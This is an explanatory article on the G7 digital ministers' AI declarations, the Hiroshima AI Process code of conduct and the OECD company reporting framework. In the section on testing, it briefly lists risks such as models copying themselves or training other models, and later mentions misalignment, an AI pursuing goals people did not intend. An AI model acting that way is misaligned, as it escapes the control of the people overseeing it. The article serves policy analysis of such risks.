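# The G7 digital and technology ministers' meetings and their declarations on artificial intelligence

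## How the ministers' meetings work and how AI came onto their agenda, 2016 to 2022

The G7 is a forum of seven countries with large, advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The G7 began in the 1970s as a place for heads of government to discuss the world economy, and it has never had a treaty, a permanent staff or the power to make law. Besides the leaders' yearly summit, ministers with the same portfolio hold their own meetings. The ministers for digital policy and technology have met in most years since 2016, and their texts have covered artificial intelligence (AI) from the start. Their best-known work is the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI.

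### How a ministerial text comes about

One member holds the G7 presidency each calendar year. It chooses the themes, hosts the meetings and proposes the first drafts of the declaration. Officials from all the members then negotiate the drafts for months in a Digital and Tech Working Group, leaving little to settle when the ministers meet. The ministers adopt the result by consensus, so any member can keep out a sentence it does not accept.

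The ministers report their results to the G7 leaders and also take requests from them. In 2016 Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese minister who chaired that year's meeting, told reporters that she would put its results before the leaders at their summit the next month, according to the transcript *Joint Press Conference* (2016) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In May 2017 the leaders, meeting at Taormina in Sicily, asked their ministers for industry and for information and communication technology (ICT) to work out a policy on innovation in production, and the ministers presented their declaration that September as a response (G7, 2017). The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, prepare the summit and handle whatever the ministers could not settle.

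A ministerial declaration is a text that all the members have negotiated and accepted. It opens with "We" and commits them politically but not legally. The presidency issues a chair's statement, or chair's summary, on its own responsibility to report what the participants discussed, and this does not commit the other members in the same way. A presidency can issue one when members cannot agree, or to cover matters that need no agreement. At Montreal in 2018, the hosts used the G7's *Chairs’ Summary* (2018) to announce up to 500 Canadian student placements in AI, and attached the negotiated statement on AI as an annex.

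The need for consensus affects the wording of the declarations. Data localisation rules, for example, oblige firms to keep data inside a country. In 2016, the ministers opposed such rules where they were "unjustifiable taking into account legitimate public policy objectives" (G7, 2016). Every government could sign this because each could regard its own rules as justified. The ministers used the same words in their 2017 and 2018 texts, as wording that every government has already accepted is the easiest for the next year's drafters to use.

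The declarations are not legally binding, which makes them easier to agree on but also means that nobody has to check whether they are carried out. In 2016 the ministers promised to follow up their declaration "at the Presidency's discretion", so later chairs could choose not to. A theme can therefore be dropped when the presidency changes hands on 1 January, unless the next chair wants to continue it or another organisation has taken it on.

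That organisation has usually been the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It attended the 2016 meeting as an observer, together with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and it writes studies for the ministers and their working group. Unlike the G7, the OECD has permanent staff, standing committees and a procedure for adopting standards in its own name. Most of the early AI proposals that lasted did so because the OECD took them up.

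### From Takamatsu to the OECD AI Principles

The G7 ICT ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first G7 meeting in 21 years. Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, brought a one-page handout from her ministry titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It set out eight principles for research and development on networked AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Each had a line of explanation. Under controllability, for example, developers were to ensure that humans could control the system. The ministry modelled the proposal on OECD guidelines on privacy and security, and wanted the G7 to lead international talks towards similar guidelines for AI.

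Accounts differ on how much of Takaichi's proposal the other ministers accepted. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation for the Japanese ministry, reported that the participating countries agreed to her proposal that they take the lead in discussing a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The Japan Times (2016) reported after the first day that Takaichi said her colleagues had generally supported further discussion. Both accounts can be right only if the ministers agreed just to keep talking, which the declaration suggests. In it, the ministers mentioned AI once, in a list of emerging technologies with 5G and robotics, and undertook to consider the "broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies "while remaining technology neutral". They included none of the eight principles. However, the British minister, Ed Vaizey, told reporters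 that Japan's approach was "very sensible" and that his government would like to help refine the principles.

Japan continued the work at home. In July 2017 an advisory group of experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society, produced draft research guidelines for international discussion. The draft had nine principles, including a new one on collaboration, which concerned how well AI systems connect and work with one another. Its wording was also softer. The 2016 handout used the word "ensuring" for human control, while the draft, in Tsuchiya's summary, asked developers to "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". One of the experts' basic aims was to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers. The ministry then produced principles for the use of AI in 2018 and guidelines for its use in 2019. The G7 never adopted the research guidelines as its own text.

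At Turin in September 2017, under Italy's presidency, the ministers gave AI its own paragraph and an annex. They introduced the term "human-centric", saying they shared "the vision of human-centric A.I. which drives innovation and growth". In the annex, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate, but now mentioned Japan's guidelines only in brackets, as an example of the events that countries had held since (G7, 2017). They acknowledged the importance of understanding the economic, ethical and legal issues, exploring approaches to regulation and preparing workers, and looked forward to more dialogue "supported by the OECD". They did not commit anyone to act by a set date. The term "human-centric" recurs in the G7's AI texts of the next three years.

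The following month the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to outline principles. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their paper into a draft recommendation and approved it in March. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's member governments adopted it at ministerial level as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Most people call its contents the OECD AI Principles. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

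The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the wider environment for AI, policy and regulation, skills and international co-operation. Neither an OECD recommendation nor a G7 declaration is legally binding, but the recommendation has formal follow-up. The OECD's committee has to report on how governments are carrying it out, first after five years and regularly after that, and the OECD has already revised the text twice. In 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI (systems that produce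 text, images and other content). In 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

It is hard to say how much of this goes back to Takamatsu. Both lists include transparency, security, safety, privacy and accountability, and the 2024 addition is close to Japan's principle of controllability. But these were common themes by 2018, and a group of 50 experts would probably have arrived at most of them unaided. The OECD's own accounts differ. Its slides on its AI work begin with the G7 meeting in Japan in April 2016, while the background note to the Recommendation begins with an OECD technology forum that year. The safest reading is that Japan supplied the idea of a short, non-binding international list and helped to advance it, and that the OECD did the drafting.

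Many governments outside the G7 also adopted the Principles. The OECD counts 42 governments that did so in May 2019, including 36 OECD members. A month later the leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

### From an expert panel to the Global Partnership on AI

A second line of work began under Canada's presidency in March 2018, when the innovation ministers, meeting in Montreal alongside the employment ministers, adopted a statement on AI. They tied economic growth to "increasing trust in and adoption of AI" and to including groups that the technology might leave behind (G7, 2018). They left much of the initiative to industry, for instance in giving guidance on when a human should intervene in an AI system's decisions. They also agreed on one concrete step, a conference of governments, companies and researchers,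 which Canada hosted that December for about 150 people.

In June the leaders took up AI in the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which cites both Turin and Montreal and makes twelve commitments. The first begins "Endeavour to promote human-centric AI", and several concern jobs, training and the position of women. The tenth encourages "voluntary codes of conduct, standards or guidelines" to improve digital security in AI. The G7 wrote its own code for AI developers five years later.

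Two days before the leaders adopted that text, Canada and France had made a more ambitious proposal. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an international study group, with a small permanent structure, whose experts "must be able to work independently". The model, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that gives governments an agreed assessment of climate research. By December the group had a name, the International Panel on AI, and a proposed mandate, published by the Government of Canada. Under that mandate, the panel would write its reports and assessments "at the request of its members", which would make it much less independent than the June statement had suggested.

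France took over the presidency in 2019 and brought the plan to the digital ministers in Paris on 15 May. Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand also attended. The meeting produced no declaration. France recorded in the G7's *Chair's Summary* that participants "discussed" the panel and that Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union had expressed interest, a list that does not include the United States. The presidency referred the question to the sherpas. The next day, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), Canada and France published a draft founding declaration with ten shared values and announced that the panel would formally launch at the leaders' summit in Biarritz in August.

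It did not happen; at Biarritz the leaders instead promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and to share research results and best practices. The second half of that promise repeats, nearly word for word, the purpose Canada and France had given their study group in 2018, but does not mention the group. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how far members keep their promises. Its *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom the top mark for this one. Those marks are weak evidence of achievement, since a promise to keep exploring is hard to break.

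In January 2020 the United States was still the only G7 member outside the project, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI. WIRED reported that the White House saw it as needless bureaucracy that might slow AI down by being too cautious. The United States also held the G7 presidency that year, so the plan could easily have failed. But in May it reversed its position and planned to join, giving China as one reason, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. On 28 May the G7 (2020) science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership, in a declaration that was otherwise about COVID-19.

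The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence started on 15 June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Their joint statement (2020) set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two centres, in Montréal and Paris, would support the experts, and the OECD would host the secretariat. The partnership relied on the OECD Recommendation for its values, so the 2019 draft declaration was no longer needed.

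The institution Canada and France got was different from the one they had first described. Their idea of a standing panel that would tell governments what the science showed, as the climate panel does, had largely disappeared by the time the Americans joined. The founders wanted the partnership to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and practical projects. In 2024 its members and OECD members agreed to merge their AI work in a single partnership at the OECD, which kept the earlier partnership's name.

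### London and Düsseldorf

The ministers gave AI less prominence under the next two presidencies. They treated it as one technology among several and launched no AI initiative on the scale of the two just described. Under the United Kingdom's presidency, they met online on 28 April 2021 and focused mainly on technical standards, the security of telecoms supply chains, internet safety and data flows between countries. Germany hosted the 2022 meeting in Düsseldorf on 10 and 11 May, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ministers there gave much of their attention to the resilience of digital infrastructure against cyberattack and to an action plan on data flows.

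With the Principles adopted and the partnership running, the ministers perhaps had no obvious next request. The routine work had in any case moved to the OECD in Paris. In February 2020 the OECD set up a network of experts and an online observatory that collects national AI policies, and in 2022 its digital policy committee created a standing Working Party on AI Governance.

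## The Takasaki meeting of 2023 and the code of conduct that followed

Japan took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2023, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The digital ministers met at Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. Three Japanese ministers co-chaired the meeting: Taro Kono for digital transformation, Takeaki Matsumoto for internal affairs and communications, and Yasutoshi Nishimura for economy, trade and industry. India, Indonesia and Ukraine sent representatives as guests.

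### What the ministers agreed at Takasaki

AI was one of six themes, along with data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies and competition. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers wrote that their 2016 discussion "helped pave the way" for the OECD AI Principles. They recommitted to "human-centric and trustworthy AI" based on those Principles, and opposed the use of AI to undermine democratic values or suppress free expression. They agreed that AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based", which in practice means stricter treatment for systems that could do more harm. They also wanted rules to suit the setting in which people use AI. Governments could accept these positions whether they planned a strict AI law or none.

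The ministers were cautious on generative AI. They saw a need to "take stock in the near term" of its opportunities and challenges, and planned further discussions that "could include" governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They suggested that the OECD analyse the effects of policy and that the Global Partnership on AI run practical projects, but they did not mention a code of conduct.

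Their most detailed commitments on AI are in Annex 5, the G7 action plan "for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI". The tools are things like risk assessments, audits, technical standards and certification schemes. If they are interoperable, a company can use much the same risk assessment in several countries even though the laws there differ. The ministers undertook to:

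- raise awareness of international AI standards, help people take part in writing them and encourage their adoption;
- try to promote dialogue through a workshop or roundtable on governance frameworks and tools;
- work with the OECD, the Global Partnership and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on tools and ways to measure trustworthiness;
- encourage developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles.

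The plan has no dates and gives no one responsibility for any item. The workshop is the only step that an outsider could easily check.

It is also unclear how ambitious the plan was. A summary by Japan's Cabinet Office gives it a broader English title, which refers to interoperability "between AI governance frameworks" instead of between tools. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also emphasises interoperability between frameworks. Making two governance frameworks compatible could mean that one country's regulator accepts another's decisions, which is much harder than the mostly technical work of making two audit methods comparable. The ministers supported both aims in general terms, but most of their practical steps concern the tools.

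The ministers made a firmer decision on data, endorsing a new body called the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership. It would bring governments, companies and others together to work on the practical obstacles to Data Free Flow with Trust, a Japanese-backed idea that data should move freely across borders as long as people can trust that it is protected. The ministers hoped to launch the body "in the coming months".

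### From a mandate for discussions to a code

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks later. In their communiqué of 20 May they told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership, "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The extract in CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* shows that they also welcomed the ministers' action plan. The leaders added a name, a working group and a deadline, but they still asked only for discussions, on nearly the same topics the ministers had chosen at Takasaki.

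Japan's communications ministry, which had brought the eight principles to Takamatsu in 2016, ran the process. According to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a report for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, the ministry set up the working group on 30 May with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry. The members were the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. They met on 31 May and 5 July. In June, Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire on generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers.

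According to 上河辺, all the respondents named disinformation and the resulting manipulation of opinion as a risk. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. Only G7 members took part, so there were at most eight replies. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner later told members of parliament that privacy ranked third, behind disinformation and copyright, and that bias and discrimination were also among the top risks. The opportunities the ministers took from the survey were higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The OECD's report on the survey, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes the results as "a snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023.

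The ministers discussed the report by video on 7 September, in a meeting that lasted an hour according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). Their statement went well beyond what the leaders had asked for in May. The ministers committed to developing guiding principles and an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" (G7 (2023)). They listed ten principles that the code might be based on, and promised overall principles for everyone involved with AI by the end of the year.

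Much of the push for a code seems to have come from Washington and Brussels. In July 2023, leading American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. One of them, Inflection AI, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments and extended them beyond the United States. Malgieri and Kamath (2023) write in *Generative AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that the principles and the code rested on EU and US drafts. Governments wrote the final code for companies to take up later, but parts of it still read like a company pledge, such as a passage on what "organizations making these commitments" should do. On this evidence, Japan provided the chair, the timetable and most of the organisation, and others provided much of the wording.

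Japan also wanted support from outside the G7. In October it hosted the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, which was open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. The government planned to present the process there and consider participants' views before reporting to the leaders, 上河辺 writes. The European Commission ran its own survey of interested groups that month. The leaders released the final texts on 30 October, which left little time for changes after either exercise.

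The leaders released two texts that day, a short set of guiding principles for developers and the longer code of conduct. They called on developers to commit to applying the code and told ministers to complete a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" by the end of the year and draw up a plan for further work (G7 (2023)). Two days later the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present adopted a declaration on the risks of AI.

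The digital ministers endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). It had the four parts the ministers had outlined in September: the OECD report, guiding principles for all AI actors, the code for developers, and joint projects. The principles for all AI actors extended the October principles, where applicable, to suppliers and users of advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how AI governance texts treat gender, points out that neither the principles nor the code mentions gender.

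### The eleven actions and how precise they are

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It applies to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. The G7 set no threshold of size or computing power, so organisations have to judge for themselves whether they are covered. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse the code as well as companies. In short, developers should:

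1. test for risks and reduce them throughout development, including before release;
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
3. report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents, working with industry, governments, researchers and civil society;
5. write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
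6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
7. help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research and investment that reduce risks;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate;
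11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The actions on public disclosure are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a transparency report and what it contains. Developers should publish one for every significant new release. It should cover, for example, their evaluations, the system's abilities and limitations, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. But the G7 did not define a "significant" release, and developers choose their own evaluations. The action on governance policies is looser, because companies decide what those policies require.

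On testing, the G7 went into detail about what to look for. Developers should use independent outside testers as well as their own, work in secure environments and test at several points, particularly before release. The risks they should consider include:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
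- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

The code sets no specific threshold for acceptable risk, so a developer could find a serious risk in every one of these areas, put some mitigation in place and still release the system. The closest it comes to a limit is in the introduction, where the G7 calls it unacceptable to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" but gives no test for "substantial". After release, developers should keep watching for problems, and the G7 encourages them to record reported incidents and reward outsiders who find weaknesses.

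The provisions on incident reporting are much vaguer. The G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name a body to receive reports. Under the code, developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. A company could reasonably say it was following the code whether it reported every serious failure to a regulator within a day or only occasionally shared information with its competitors.

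The security measures are more concrete. Developers should restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who obtains them can run a copy. They should also store the weights securely, have a process for handling vulnerabilities and run a programme to detect insider threats. How strong these defences need to be depends on "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which the company assesses.

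The code is unusually exact about what a label should contain. The data attached to AI-generated content should identify the service or model that made it, but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from their systems. These provisions apply only "where appropriate and technically feasible", and in 2023 watermarks were easy to remove, particularly from text.

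The actions on research, global problems and standards are mainly statements of priorities. The G7 named no sum of money, share of staff or particular standard, so almost any large developer could cite work it was already doing. The wording on data is weaker still. The only firm instruction is to comply with the law, which developers already had to do. Otherwise, the G7 only "encouraged" them to take "appropriate measures" on data quality and "appropriate safeguards" for privacy and copyright.

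Members had put copyright and privacy among their chief worries in the survey, so it is odd that the ministers' September list had no separate item on either, apart from a mention of privacy policies. The ministers said then that they would keep considering both, and the eleventh action is the result. Disinformation, which every respondent named, received more attention, through the labelling provisions and plans for joint research on detecting it.

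Other changes between September and October strengthened some commitments and weakened others. The negotiators extended the first principle from safety measures before release to measures covering the whole life of a system, and added incident reporting to the item on sharing information. But they also inserted "where technically feasible" into the action on labelling, and replaced "alignment with" recognised standards with their adoption "where appropriate".

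### How governments with different rules could all sign

The members had very different plans for regulating AI in 2023. The EU was in the last months of negotiating its AI Act, a binding law with duties for the providers of general-purpose models. The law would apply in the three G7 countries that belong to the EU: France, Germany and Italy.

The United States had no comparable federal law and relied on AI companies' voluntary commitments. On 30 October, the day the G7 published the code, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI and required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. The order was binding, but a later president could revoke it, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

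Malgieri and Kamath report that Japan had no plans for statutory rules on generative AI and was preparing new guidelines for businesses instead. In September 2023 Canada published its own voluntary code for organisations that develop or manage advanced generative AI, as a stopgap while parliament considered a binding bill.

All of them could accept the G7 code because nearly all its practical demands fall on developers rather than governments. For the EU, it was a temporary measure until the AI Act applied, and the G7 wrote that developers should follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The United States got an international version of promises its companies had already made. Japan got the kind of non-binding international text it had proposed in 2016, and Canada had issued a similar text a few weeks before.

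At Takasaki, the ministers recognised that "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" for achieving trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". The G7 kept a version of this clause in later texts. In May the leaders added that work on AI governance would be "respectful of legally binding frameworks", according to *G7 commits devising global AI standards*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September the ministers said approaches could range from "legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", or combine them. The code allows jurisdictions "their own unique approaches".

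A generous reading of the clause is that accepting the differences between members' laws is a sensible place to start, since there would be no need to make their systems interoperable if they all had the same law. The members also agreed on quite a lot. The EU and the United States accepted one list of good practices, some of them fairly specific, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the framework as "a promising signal of international alignment".

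But the members did not agree on whether governments should make developers follow those practices. The clause let them leave that question open and still agree on what careful developers should do, so no member had to change its plans in order to sign. The members also differed on the narrower question of copyright. Malgieri and Kamath note that Japanese law already shielded the developers of foundation models from copyright claims, while EU negotiators were considering a duty to respect owners who had reserved their rights. A precise rule that suited both would have been hard to write, which probably explains why the wording on copyright is so weak.

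Malgieri and Kamath proposed that G7 governments work towards a stronger form of interoperability called "AI adequacy", a term reminiscent of the EU's practice of recognising other countries' data protection laws as adequate for data to be sent there. The code has no such arrangement, so a company that carried out all eleven actions would still have to show separately that it complied with the AI Act.

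## How the code is applied: company reports to the OECD and what they show

The G7 gave developers a code of conduct but assigned nobody to check whether they followed it. Italy took this up during its 2024 presidency. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March, the ministers committed to developing ways of monitoring the code, and their working group asked the OECD to design them, according to the Italian presidency's summary in the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer and opened the final version on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

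### Who reports and what the OECD checks

An organisation answers the questionnaire online, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name on its AI policy website, OECD.AI. The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. Its seven sections covered the code's eleven actions, with topics ranging from risk identification to benefits for people and the world.

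Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in another country that has adopted the OECD AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot report.

OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD then lists it under a "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process, but warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem because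 OECD staff do not check the substance.

### One question and two answers

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". This question corresponds to the code's first action, on identifying and reducing risks.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses a scorecard to rate its models on several kinds of risk. The scorecard covers both a model's capabilities and its "post-mitigation risk", the risk that remains after OpenAI adds safeguards. The answer came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, which requires stronger safeguards for a model that scores "High". The scale is OpenAI's own, and the answer gives outsiders no way to check a score.

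Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with a link: "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". It handles most of the questionnaire in the same way. The Hub page now called Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes thresholds of capability and use that trigger particular security measures, and lists the Hiroshima code as a related commitment. Anthropic has rewritten the page since it reported in April 2025, so readers who follow the link now see a newer answer than the one it originally gave. The current text refers to SB 53, a law on frontier AI that California enacted in September 2025.

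### The first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. Twelve came from the companies that had committed at the launch. The others included the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, the Israeli developer AI21, some very small consultancies and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School. Six more organisations, including Amazon, Hitachi and Infosys, reported by the end of the year, bringing the total to 25.

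The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), used 20 company reports to compare practices under each of the seven headings. According to MLex's summary (2025), larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and often gave clients the information in their contracts. The analysis describes what companies reported but does not test whether their methods worked.

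Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), researchers at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave a less favourable review in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the answers in the reports mostly "high-level and difficult to verify". Few organisations separated what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would let a reader judge it.

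The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models. In Bogen and colleagues' list, Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. Length is a poor measure of quality, especially when one company pastes in text that another links to. But the common questionnaire was meant to put the answers side by side, and a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave some of the least detailed answers, though they could easily have written more.

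Bogen and colleagues found benefits mostly within the companies. Filling in the questionnaire helped staff clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. This could well improve conduct, although the evidence comes largely from organisations that chose to take part.

### Version 2.0 and the reports of October 2026

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD wanted more participation from small firms and from companies that use AI without building models. Respondents now state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy systems, and answer the questions recommended for that role. Many questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each describes it.

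The questions on risk are more exact. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation ticks whether it has set thresholds at which a capability, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, requires extra safeguards. It must then explain at what point it would consider a severe risk "unreasonable". Other questions cover who decides whether to release a system, on what evidence, and whether any government AI safety institute took part in red-teaming. New boxes cover risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and from several agents interacting.

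This partly answers the criticism that the code is loosely worded, but the code itself has not changed and still contains no threshold. A company without formal thresholds can describe its decision process instead. Some of the tick-box options are also lenient. Under safeguards for the lawful use of training data, a company can tick that it respects "do not train" signals on websites. It can also tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which is closer to a legal argument for using copyrighted work than to a safeguard for its owners. Companies also helped develop the questions. Microsoft said it contributed to the OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia.

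More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by the time of the launch (OECD, 2026). The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October, and four more followed by the end of November. In the OECD's list, 16 of the 31 organisations had also reported in the first round, in 2025. Nine of the 31 were French, whereas no French organisation had reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so its government's encouragement probably contributed to the increase. No organisation in either round was listed under Italy, whose presidency had commissioned the framework, or under the United Kingdom.

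Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds, and Canada's Cohere joined in the second. Meta, xAI and France's Mistral AI had not reported by the end of November 2026, although Mistral was among those that pledged in May. Amazon had also pledged, but its only report dated from October 2025. Amazon and Mistral can still be included in the OECD's next full analysis, which will cover reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Many of the new participants, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP and the freelancer marketplace Malt, are far from the frontier of AI development.

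OECD staff have begun to publish early findings. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from 23 November, introduced the 31 reports and presented them as evidence of how organisations put their commitments on AI risk into practice. The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from 1 December, gives these counts on agents:

| What organisations reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 |
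| Have specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of those 26 |
| Describe how they cover agents in risk management over a system's life | 16 of those 26 |
| Assess the whole system, not just the model | 8 of those 26 |

The last row matters because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can access. The same model is more dangerous when connected to a company's email and payment systems than in a chat window. The eight organisations look at the agent's tools, data, memory and connections as well as the model. One of them, with fewer than ten employees, checks each tool for "what it could do without human action". The other 18 of the 26 organisations that use agents may do something similar without having described it. Even so, six of the 26 reported no specific practice for identifying the risks, although all had volunteered to explain their risk management.

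### What a company's own account can show

A report puts a company's description of its policies on record. Customers, journalists and regulators can later compare that description with what the company does, and can compare one year's report with the next to see whether the company has dropped a promise. A blank or vague answer is weak evidence that a company lacks a practice, since it may do more than it publishes. A report does not prove that staff follow the policies, that the tests were good or that a safeguard worked. Checking those things would require someone outside the company to have access to its records, staff or systems.

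Self-reporting also lets companies choose which risks to talk about. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, roughly the risk of an AI system pursuing goals that people did not intend. The sample left out some leading developers because they were not publicly listed at the time. Saeri and colleagues call the Hiroshima framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", and recommend asking companies which risks they face and which measures address each one. Version 2.0 comes close, but its main question is how a company classifies risks, which a company can answer without acknowledging any particular risk.

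One good defence of the framework is that public answers to common questions are better than scattered policy documents, and that the tick-boxes make the answers easier to compare. However, in earlier interviews that Bogen and colleagues describe, companies objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

The other reply is that voluntary reporting complements the law and can help prepare for later legal requirements. Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary disclosures, then gained a common framework, and later became a legal requirement. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The example supports common reporting standards, but the cut came after reporting became compulsory.

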